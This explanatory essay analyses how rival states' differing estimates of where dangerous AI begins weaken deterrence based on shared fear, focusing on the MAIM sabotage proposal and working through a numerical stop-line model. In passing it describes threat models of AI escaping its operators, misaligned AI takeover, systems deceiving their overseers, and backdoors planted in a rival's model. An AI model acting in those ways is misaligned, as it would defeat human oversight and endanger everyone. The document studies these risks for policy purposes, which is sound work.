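# When rival states disagree about where dangerous AI begins: effects on deterrence built on shared fear

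## What restraint based on shared fear is, and what it assumes

Shared-fate deterrence is restraint between rival states based on a shared belief that a catastrophe in any one state's AI project would ruin them all. A government that holds this belief has reason to hold back its own project and to want its rivals to hold back theirs, whatever else divides them. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which lead AI development. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy, although the mechanism is different.

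### Deterrence, loss of control and the danger threshold

Deterring a rival means making it hold back by changing what it expects to happen if it goes ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define it broadly as "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior". The familiar case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state that launches a nuclear attack must expect a devastating one in return, so neither side launches. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists a clear red line among the things that make MAD stable. The line is clear because a nuclear attack has either happened or it hasn't.

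Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in a way that they can no longer stop or reverse. Writers on the subject usually mean something drastic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes an AI that disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals people do not share, and says human extinction would probably follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways control could be lost. Societies could hand so many decisions to automated systems that they cannot take them back. One person could release a capable AI without safeguards. AI research that runs without humans could also outpace its safeguards, and the paper warns that in this case there may be only one chance, because nobody could return to a safer configuration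 afterwards.

The danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which loss of control would occur. Nobody knows where it lies. Treating it as a single level is also a simplification, because a slow handover of decisions has no obvious tipping point, and better safeguards would presumably raise the threshold by letting people keep control of more capable systems. But a government deciding whether a project may continue needs at least a rough idea of how near the danger is, so states estimate the threshold, and their estimates can differ.

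Shared-fate deterrence differs from MAD because the harm comes from the state's own laboratory, not from an enemy. The state doesn't have to judge whether an enemy could and would strike back, and no one has to make a threat that might be a bluff. A loose precedent dates from 1945, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. As Hendrycks and colleagues retell it, Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable, Compton answered three in a million, the calculated risk was lower, and the test went ahead. A higher result would have been a reason to stop even if there had been no enemy.

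The weakness of restraint based on shared fear is that it depends entirely on belief. A missile fleet exists whatever a rival general thinks of it, and he can watch the tests. The prospect of losing control of a future AI restrains a government only if it already takes that prospect seriously and thinks its own project is getting close to such an AI.

### The MAIM proposal

The best-known scheme that draws on this fear, proposed in March 2025, is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival AI project they find intolerably dangerous. Its proponents were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

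The argument starts with a state that tries to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible path to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous AI research. The original paper's example is an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

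If the racing state loses control of what it builds, its rival may not survive. The rival may not survive even if the racing state keeps control, because the technology might produce weapons strong enough to cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and interfering looks feasible, because Hendrycks and colleagues judge that a capable state could disrupt such a project fairly easily, while protecting one would take years and enormous sums. So the rival will interfere before the project nears completion. The racing state can work this out in advance, so it should expect to lose its project if it makes a bid for dominance, and that expectation deters it from trying.

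The paper arranges forms of interference on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want rivals to explain the ladder to one another beforehand, so that a state whose project suffers a cyberattack understands why and does not mistake it for the start of a general war.

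Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's project because of what the project may become, not in retaliation for an earlier attack as under MAD, which the name echoes. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the target need not even know who attacked, since the prospect of losing the project deters either way. The term "preemption" is debatable, because preemptive action answers an attack that seems imminent, while preventive action forestalls a later danger. Sabotaging a training run that might go wrong next year looks more like prevention, and the 2025 paper's own abstract uses the phrase "preventive sabotage".

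MAIM also has a more modest aim than MAD. It is supposed to give states some years to build up inspection and verification and move to a more durable arrangement.

The boldest claim in the paper is that MAIM is already the default. On this account nobody has to negotiate it into existence, because the vulnerability of AI projects and the motives of rival states already produce it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, usefully separates this descriptive claim from the normative one, that governments ought to make the standoff more stable. He breaks the descriptive claim into steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the worried rival, though he notes that the roles could be swapped:

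- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts this at about 70%.
- Given that expectation, China does enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months: about 60%.
- Given both, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly one chance in four. The figures are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent. They may not be, because, as he notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the Americans to escalate. Still, one in four is well below what most people would mean by "default".

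Barnett and Scher worry that this type of standoff stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects and disrupt them, and both conditions could change with the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to adapt once security officials understand the stakes. That concession is in tension with the claim that the regime already exists. The claim is easier to defend as a prediction that states may come to act on the existing incentives for sabotage.

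### Fear of lost control and fear of domination

MAIM is only partly shared-fate deterrence. A state might hold back because it fears its own project, or because it fears what its rival will do to that project. The rival also has two distinct motives for acting, which are easy to confuse because the argument joins them closely.

If a state loses control of its AI project, it suffers along with everyone else, so it shares an interest with its rivals in preventing that. Its allies have a stake too. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would have grounds for grave concern about a state that starts an intelligence recursion. Domination through AI is different because the state building it wants that outcome and only its rivals lose, so an ally might be quite comfortable with the prospect.

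Fear of lost control depends on how capable a system is compared with the danger threshold, while fear of domination depends on how far one state leads the other. Delaney denies that there is any discrete threshold for superintelligence at which American supremacy would follow automatically. He thinks the gap matters, and that China is unlikely to end up disempowered if its systems always stay nearly as good as American ones. Two states with equally capable systems therefore have little reason to fear domination by each other, but as much reason as ever to fear that one of them will lose control.

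Suppose two rival states disagree about when AI becomes dangerous. One thinks people can keep control of systems far beyond today's, and the other thinks trouble starts soon. At a capability level between those two estimates, fear of losing control gives the confident state no reason to stop. Its rival is afraid, but the confident state thinks the rival is mistaken or is exaggerating to slow it down. The fear is no longer shared, so the only restraint it still provides comes from the worried state's alarm and what that state is prepared to do about it.

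Fear of domination can survive even complete disagreement about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, because the two governments may still agree that whoever did control one would be overwhelmingly powerful. Confidence that control is possible may even increase this fear, since an AI that its owner can steer is a better weapon than one that nobody can steer. The same confidence also makes a state's own project more tempting.

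Fear of domination also rests on contested beliefs. One reason for doubt, which Delaney lists, is that even a superintelligence might fail to neutralise every nuclear warhead, which could leave dozens available for retaliation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count war, being overtaken and losing control as separate dangers. They suspect that policymakers with no concrete experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. A government that dismisses it fears neither being overtaken nor losing control.

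In Delaney's reconstruction, the argument for MAIM would still work without fear of losing control of AI. Its first step is about disempowerment. The threat of a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a supporting reason, because its takeover would be no better for China than American supremacy. So if MAIM does restrain states, the restraint may depend little on shared fear, and evidence that rivals deter one another would not by itself show that they agree about the danger.

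### The assumption about where danger begins

Fear of losing control can restrain both sides only if they see the danger starting at roughly the same point. Hendrycks and colleagues set a looser condition, which is that states must "collectively recognize their strategic situation". But two governments can agree that loss of control would be a catastrophe for humanity and still disagree by years about when a project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to raising this problem when they write that, without coordination, whether a state starts an intelligence recursion depends on its own estimate of how likely a loss of control is.

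In a 2023 article cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. This older proposal rests on a related assumption, that there is a level of capability outsiders can watch for and act against in time. Signatories could at least agree on that level when they signed the treaty, but rivals without a treaty have no such occasion. Rendall and colleagues expect that even actors who are trying to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe. A project could then enter a range that its owner considers safe and its rival considers catastrophic.

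At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping urged Donald Trump to help keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of the technology at the same summit. Three days later Wang, the MAIM co-author, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

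There are four views of what happens when rival states disagree about where dangerous AI begins. The first is that the more cautious state sets the limit for both, because its alarm is enough to endanger a project even when the state running it feels safe. The second is that the disagreement leads to war, because the worried state attacks and the confident state sees only aggression against harmless work. The third is that fear of shared ruin does not stop a race in the first place, so the least cautious state sets the pace. The fourth is that restraint can work without an agreed threshold, provided that rivals keep signalling what they will not tolerate and have other reasons to hold back.

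## How two states come to draw the line in different places

When one government says an AI project is safe to continue and a rival says it is close to catastrophe, they may disagree about where the danger threshold lies. They may instead agree on the threshold but disagree about how far the project has already got. Or their best guesses on both may match, but one government is much less sure of them and so has to allow for the danger starting earlier than it expects.

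Governments with identical beliefs can still draw the line in different places if they differ in risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe each will accept before it stops or acts. More knowledge of AI would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which risks are worth taking. From outside, it looks the same as other disagreements about where the danger begins, because a rival mostly sees where a government stops and has to guess why.

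Estimates of the threshold can differ because people have different failures in mind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and even the pessimists follow several. In one, AI systems learn to improve or replicate themselves and escape control. In another, capabilities advance faster than safety work and governance. A government that believes the first will watch for one particular ability, while one that believes the second will think the threshold moves depending on how well safety research keeps up.

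### The stop line

A simple model shows how these differences combine. Its numbers are all illustrations, on an arbitrary scale of AI capability.

A state's best guess of the threshold is μ and its best guess of the project's position is x. It is uncertain about both, and the model gives each uncertainty the shape of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the two are independent, the distance between position and threshold also follows a bell curve, centred on x − μ, with a variance s² equal to the sum of the two variances. The project is past the threshold if that distance is above zero, so the state's estimated risk is

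risk = Φ((x − μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The state stops when this risk reaches its tolerance. Solving for x gives its stop line:

stop line = μ + s · Φ⁻¹(tolerance)

If a state tolerates less than a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, Φ⁻¹ of that tolerance is negative, so the state stops below its best guess of where the threshold lies. The more uncertain or cautious the state is, the further below it stops.

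State A thinks the threshold is at 100, with s = 10, and tolerates a 10% risk, so its stop line is 87.2. State B thinks the threshold is at 80, also with s = 10, and tolerates only a 1% risk, so its stop line is 56.7. In the disputed zone between these lines, A is willing to continue work and B wants it to stop.

| Capability level | Risk as A sees it | Risk as B sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 (B's stop line) | less than 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
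| 77.5 | about 1% | about 40% |
| 87.2 (A's stop line) | 10% | about 76% |

The zone is about 30 points wide. Twenty come from the states' different estimates of the threshold and about ten from their different tolerances, so about a third of the gap would remain even if they agreed on the threshold.

### Gaps between states that share a best guess

Suppose two governments both put the threshold at 90 and tolerate a 5% risk. One is fairly sure of its estimate (s = 5) and stops at 81.8. The other is very unsure (s = 20) and stops at 57.1. Their stop lines are nearly 25 points apart, even though they have the same estimate of where the danger begins.

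People who write thresholds for AI already reason like the unsure government. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets conservative thresholds because reliable estimates of the risk do not exist. That seems sensible, but a state that trusts its own estimates will see no need for the extra margin. Uncertainty also lowers the stop line more for a cautious state. Each extra point of s lowers it by about 1.3 points at a tolerance of 10%, and by 2.3 points at 1%.

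Disagreement about a project's position can defeat even a line that both states have accepted. Suppose two states agree on a threshold of 90, s = 10 and a tolerance of 5%. Both would stop at 73.6, and they could write that number into a treaty. One of them then runs a project that it places at 68. Its rival, which depends on intelligence reports and suspects concealment, places the same project at 80. The owner estimates a risk of 1.4% and believes it is keeping the treaty, while the rival estimates a risk of 16% and believes the owner has broken it.

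Real proposals are more exposed to this than the example, because they seldom contain a number like 73.6. One sample threshold in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* covers autonomous research that speeds up machine learning by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control, and leaves both values blank. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes "meaningful uplift", a phrase for AI that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, on similar grounds. The phrase identifies the right concern but lacks the quantities needed to enforce it consistently. Rival governments could sign a text like that in good faith and then each supply its own numbers.

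### How much risk a state accepts

The risk a state will tolerate depends on what it thinks it stands to gain. If, compared with stopping, success would bring a gain of G and catastrophe a loss of C, going ahead is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe is below G/(G + C). State A's tolerance of 10% fits a government that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good, and State B's 1% fits one that considers it ninety-nine times as bad.

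What a state gains by continuing (G) depends on what its rival would do if it stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this by giving each state a critical level of catastrophic risk, above which its best response is to pause. That level varies with the capability gap between the states, so a government's tolerance for risk could change during a race even if its scientists learned nothing new.

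Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition will push tolerance for risk very high. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. They would rather governments stayed near Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the model, if state A kept its relaxed view of the threshold but adopted Compton's tolerance, its stop line would fall from 87.2 to 54.7, slightly below B's. A difference in tolerance alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the whole disputed zone.

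The Compton story is less reliable than this use of it suggests. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for a calculation behind it and found none. The Los Alamos analysis argues that it is unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but it provides no basis for deriving a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Bethe also wrote, in a published letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

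Whether Compton said it is disputed. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected her. The number has also changed in retelling. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which names the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant", calls the story apocryphal and gives a figure ten times higher.

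The date matters more for the argument about tolerance. Hendrycks and colleagues place the exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when the race was over. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the meeting between Oppenheimer and Compton to the summer of 1942 and, drawing on Compton's memoir, reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments. RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017) quotes Compton's view, from the same memoir, that if ignition were possible, "these bombs must never be made". Compton added that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

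If that recollection is accurate, Compton held a very strict standard in the middle of a race against an enemy he had good reason to fear. That is some evidence against the idea that competition must raise tolerance for risk, but only weak evidence, because he wrote it down after the war, when he had nothing to lose by being strict. The three-in-a-million figure is best treated as an example of how low a tolerance might be, not as the rule anyone used to approve the 1945 test.

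Kent mainly discusses a better-documented case, the particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group calculated that the chance was below two in a hundred million over ten years and described this as a safe bound. Kent replied that consistency with official policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations were given no weight. His annual limit is about two million times lower than the group's. The difference came from his view of what risk is acceptable and did not require a different theory of the collisions. Governments have had far less practice at choosing an acceptable risk for AI.

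### Why each side accuses the other

A government's actions reveal at most its stop line. Many combinations of threshold, confidence and tolerance produce the same stop line, so a rival has to guess which combination lies behind it. The easiest assumption is that the other government sees the danger the same way the rival does.

Suppose B assumes that A shares its beliefs about the danger. B watches A's project pass 77.5, where B puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, and learns that A intends to continue to 87.2, where B puts it at 76%. B concludes that A is reckless because A seems willing to accept a 76% chance of ruining everyone.

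A makes the same mistake in reverse. B demands a halt at 56.7, where A puts the risk at less than one in 100,000. Only an extraordinarily timid government would find so small a risk intolerable, and A doesn't believe that B is that timid. A therefore concludes that B's alarm is a pretext to gain time to catch up.

Both conclusions are false in the example, since A's real tolerance is 10% and B's is 1%. But stating those tolerances honestly would help little. If A promises to stop once the risk reaches 10%, B believes the chance of catastrophe at that level is already about 75%. If B says it accepts a risk of 1%, A calculates from its own beliefs that B should accept work up to 76.7, so B's protest at 56.7 looks to A like a violation of B's own principle.

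The suspicions are also reasonable. A state that fears domination has a motive to exaggerate the danger of losing control of AI, because a halt would keep its rival from overtaking it, while a state that expects to win has a motive to play the danger down. Each government's behaviour could have an innocent explanation, but its rival can't rule out bad faith.

B could give evidence of its sincerity by halting its own project at 56.7 while A's inspectors watched. This would be better evidence than a speech because B would have to give something up. But the state that is behind has the most obvious motive for a pretext, and a state whose project has only reached 45 cannot yet show that it would stop at 56.7.

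### What would settle each kind of disagreement

The natural remedy for a disagreement about the threshold is shared research into how control fails, ideally with experiments that both sides helped design. States that disagree about position need inspection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added processor that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply their own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs did not match.

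Even this would leave some doubt about position. Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand, and calculate that this step would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They propose other layers of detection, so the overall odds should be better, but a suspicious government would still have reason to worry.

States can resolve differences in confidence with more evidence of any relevant kind, but they need to bargain over differences in tolerance, since neither is mistaken about a fact. One state might compensate the other for delay, or they might agree to halt together so that neither falls behind by stopping. Such a deal reduces G in the formula above.

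The running example shows how much each remedy achieves by itself. To see the effect of inspection, suppose that each state's s of 10 combines an uncertainty of 8 about the threshold with an uncertainty of 6 about position, and that inspectors remove all the uncertainty about position.

| Remedy applied to both states | A's stop line | B's stop line | Width of disputed zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 56.7 | about 30 |
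| Shared research brings both threshold estimates to 90 | 77.2 | 66.7 | about 10 |
| A bargain sets both tolerances at 5% | 83.6 | 63.6 | 20 |
| More evidence halves s, best guesses unchanged | 93.6 | 68.4 | about 25 |
| Inspection reduces s to 8 | 89.7 | 61.4 | about 28 |

Inspection helps least here because A and B already agree on the project's position. Even if inspectors certified it as exactly 77.5, A would still see almost no danger and B would still put the risk above a third. In the treaty example, inspection could have resolved the whole dispute because one rival placed the project at 68 and the other placed it at 80.

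Evidence that halves both states' uncertainty without changing their best guesses narrows the zone slightly but widens the disagreement inside it. At a capability of 90, A originally puts the risk at 16% and B at 84%. With s = 5, those figures become 2% and 98%. Good evidence should also bring the best guesses closer together, which would shrink the zone much further. But it may not do so if each state gathers evidence in its own laboratories, or if the two draw different lessons from a record of safe operation.

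A government that picks the wrong remedy may also do some harm. If A opens its data centres to inspectors and B's demands barely change, A will probably conclude that the demands were never about safety.

### Where the model misleads

The model assumes that control is lost at some point, but a slow handover of decisions to AI may have no such point. Two governments could agree on every fact about a society partway through such a handover and still disagree about whether it had lost control.

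There may also be several thresholds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses multiple independent catastrophic risks, that even one type of risk could materialise at very different stages of development, and that solving alignment would remove only the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI. So A might be right about the level at which an AI could escape its operators, while B was right that catastrophic misuse becomes possible much earlier. If both governments argued only about "dangerous AI", they might not notice that they meant different risks.

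Capability also has several dimensions. A system might be superb at AI research and poor at deceiving its overseers. If A judges projects mainly by their ability to deceive and B by their ability to do research, they will disagree about how close the system is to the line, even with full access to it. A line based on a single measurable ability may also miss the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers split over whether red lines would work. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. Two states might therefore agree on a line because it is easy to measure, while each privately doubts that it marks the danger.

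The very small probabilities are especially doubtful because they depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where nobody has data. A's estimate of less than one in 100,000 at B's stop line holds only if A's model is correct. If A allowed just a 1% chance that B's model was the right one, its estimate would rise more than tenfold, to about one in 10,000. That is still far below A's tolerance, so A would carry on. But a government that claimed to meet Compton's standard would need to be almost certain that its model was correct.

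Finally, the formula gives the risk at one moment, while a race produces one system after another. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* suggests measuring a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each new system carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that A had kept control throughout would drop below half by the seventh system, even if A's stated tolerance was 10% and it never exceeded it.

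## The view that the more cautious state sets the limit

Perhaps the disagreement doesn't matter, because one frightened rival is enough to restrain the other. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it, rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such projects to be disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", a condition that doesn't require the target to share the fear. If each rival can act alone, the more cautious state sets the limit for both, and the more confident one has to stop at a level it considers perfectly safe.

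### When the worried state strikes

State B compares the harm a strike would prevent with the trouble it would cause. It strikes if

chance the strike works × B's estimated risk × cost of ruin > expected cost of escalation

Suppose A's project has reached 77.5 in the running illustration, where B puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for B, in arbitrary units, and a strike has a 50% chance of working. The strike is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 to B. If B expects to lose 15 from escalation, it strikes. A's own estimate of the risk, about 1%, doesn't affect B's decision.

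B sets the limit, but well above the level it would like. With these numbers, B strikes only once its estimate of the risk passes 30%, which happens at a capability of 74.8. B's own stop line is 56.7. Between those two levels, B finds A's work intolerable but would lose more by attacking than by letting it continue. The threat can therefore lower A's limit from 87.2 to 74.8 at best, which removes about 12 of the 30 points in the disputed zone.

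### When the confident state stops

A stops if

A's estimate of the chance that B will strike × A's loss from a strike > A's gain from continuing

Suppose A values success at 10 and ruin at -90, the nine-to-one ratio implied by its 10% tolerance. At 77.5, A expects a net gain of about 9 if nobody interferes. A strike would mean a loss of 30, counting the lost gain, the wrecked equipment and the danger of a wider conflict. If A thinks a strike has a 10% chance, its expected loss is 3, which is less than the gain, so it continues. At 50%, the expected loss is 15, so it stops.

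The result depends on whether A believes B is alarmed, and A can believe this and still think B's scientists are wrong. B doesn't need to convince A that it will definitely strike, because in this example A stops once it thinks the chance of a strike is above 30%. Convincing A of this is much easier than settling a scientific dispute, and this is the best argument for the view.

But A can easily misjudge B. If A assumes that B privately shares A's estimate of the risk, it calculates that a strike at 77.5 would gain B less than one unit and lose it 15. A concludes that B is bluffing and continues. B isn't bluffing, so it will attack unless the two reach a bargain first.

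Delaney worries that Americans might dismiss a real Chinese warning because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He thinks a gradual climb up the escalation ladder could show that China was serious. Hendrycks and Khoja, who also defend leaving red lines somewhat ambiguous, likewise see early escalation as a way to tell the target that it has crossed a line. But a small attack is weak evidence that a state is willing to launch a large one. Suppose a cyberattack works 20% of the time and B loses 5 from the resulting escalation, while a missile strike works 90% of the time and B loses 60. B would start to find the cyberattack worthwhile at 73.3 and the missile strike only at 84.3. A could therefore suffer the cyberattack and still reasonably doubt that a missile strike was coming.

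### Whether stopping costs as much as an attack

A may continue even if it believes B's threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, object that a state loses essentially as much by halting as by being attacked, because it loses its programme either way. If so, A's loss from a strike in the model would shrink from 30 to 9, the amount it hoped to gain. A would then continue even if it were 95% sure that B would strike, because it could succeed only by continuing.

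In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could use it to prevent the attack, so the threat of attack might encourage states to develop it faster. Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar worry about speed by pointing out that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

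Their best answer to the objection about how much A would have to give up is that rivals can limit the threat to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and leave safer ones alone. Suppose a slower method that B tolerates would bring A a gain of 6. Even if A would lose only its programme in a strike, it would now do better to switch methods once it put the chance of a strike above one third. The objection is strong against a demand to give up advanced AI but much weaker against a demand to develop it differently. It becomes strong again if B also fears the slower method, which it may well do when the two states disagree about where danger begins.

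Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage threats are useful against a state that races regardless, because they force it to divert resources from research to protection. They add that if the state protects itself and ignores every demand for transparency, its rivals have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The first point seems right. The second is doubtful when the states disagree about the danger, because an innocent A would also protect its data centres, since it expects attacks on work that it considers harmless.

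Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND's other complaint, that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and arguably an act of war. That reply may be fair to a state that wants dominance, but it fits A less well if A simply thinks its project is safe and B is wrong. A would see the threat as coercion, and governments often resist coercion even when giving way would do them less harm.

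Delaney sees this difficulty from the American side, where submission might look weak and hawks might prevail over officials who wanted to negotiate. He suggests that Washington could save face by saying it is slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That would be hard for a government that had spent months insisting its work was safe.

### Whether the worried state can and will strike

Whether the more cautious state sets the limit also depends on how well sabotage works. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centres, move training to other facilities, or spread it across many sites. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's forum post announcing the 2025 paper, estimated that the effects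 of a cyberattack would last days to weeks.

If that reader is right, a successful strike only postpones the danger. Suppose B thinks the delay removes a quarter of the risk, perhaps because it allows time for negotiation or safety research. The strike in the example is then worth 5 instead of 20, so B does not attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage much easier than this. Large AI data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney adds that sabotage could work without destroying anything. China might insert a backdoor into an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the Americans might then hesitate to use the model for anything sensitive.

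This dispute about effectiveness moves the limit a long way. The table changes one assumption at a time in the illustration.

| Assumption | Capability at which B starts to strike |
|---|---|
| Strike works 50% of the time, escalation costs 15 | 74.8 |
| Strike works 90% of the time | 70.3 |
| Strike works 30% of the time | 80.0 |
| Escalation costs 40 | 88.4 |
| Strike works 15% of the time or less | never |

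At 88.4, B's threat is useless because A stops at 87.2 anyway. In the last row, B does nothing even if it is certain that ruin is coming.

A can therefore escape the limit in two obvious ways, by making strikes less likely to work or by making B suffer more for launching them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, propose the first, through a more resilient American AI ecosystem. Mazarr wants something similar, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress. They see resilience as a way to prevent war, but it would also remove the pressure that is supposed to make a confident state stop.

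Partial resilience might be worse than either extreme. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher note that security has to fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep non-state thieves from stealing AI systems but poor enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

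The second method, which Wildeford and Delaney discuss, is to promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader could not treat even sabotage low on the escalation ladder as low-risk. Missiles would be riskier still, since Delaney notes that China's long-range missiles seem unable to deliver a conventional strike that the Americans would know was not nuclear.

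Leaders may also not be sure enough of the danger to act. Wildeford and Delaney think they would need to be very confident, because bombing a data centre would be an unusual step to take against AI training, which is normal today. In the example, leaders who insisted on being 90% sure of catastrophe would wait until 92.8, by which point A would already have stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. This argument is persuasive about espionage and preparation. It is less useful for judging whether a president or general secretary would approve an attack that might start a war, and the attacks that would need such approval are the most likely to stop a determined state.

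Delaney's guesses suggest roughly how these considerations might balance. His first two steps together imply a 42% chance that China comes to expect disempowerment and then does serious damage. That is above the 30% at which A stops in the example. If A's gain from continuing were 20 instead of 9, 42% would no longer be enough. A strike would then leave A 41 worse off, because A would lose the larger gain too, so A would stop only above about 49%. A state that expects AI to bring it world leadership might put the gain higher still.

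### Whether the cautious state trails, leads or races

The threat is most believable when the cautious state is behind, because it then fears domination as well as lost control. Suppose B thinks that if A keeps control of its AI, A has an even chance of dominating B, and that B would count domination as a loss of 50. B now starts to strike at a level of 65.0 instead of 74.8. Most of its motive at that level is fear of domination, so A may well accuse it of using safety as a pretext. Even if A were right, it would still have to stop if it believed B would strike.

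A trailing state can also reduce its fear of domination by stealing the leader's AI. One commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford's article counts such theft as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft does not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, and it leaves two governments with a dangerous system instead of one.

If B, the cautious state, leads, it reaches 56.7 first and stops there while A catches up. Until A reaches 74.8, B is unwilling either to continue or to strike, so it must watch A catch up and pull ahead. Few governments would find that easy to bear. B might strike earlier, since it would now fear domination too, or it might abandon its stop line and resume development.

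The second choice would undermine its threat. If B's project had also reached 77.5 and the risks from the two projects were independent, B would put the chance that at least one ends in ruin at 64%. Disabling A's project would reduce this by 24 points, to 40%. With an even chance of success, a strike would reduce the risk by 12 points on average, which is less than the 15 B would lose by striking, so B would not strike. The risks would actually be closely linked, because if the danger threshold lies below 77.5, both projects have passed it. Disabling only A's project would therefore reduce the risk even less.

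B's racing also gives A a reason to doubt that B is really alarmed, and it makes a strike riskier for B. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while continuing its own. MIRI describes MAIM as including limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against others, and these calculations suggest the limits are essential.

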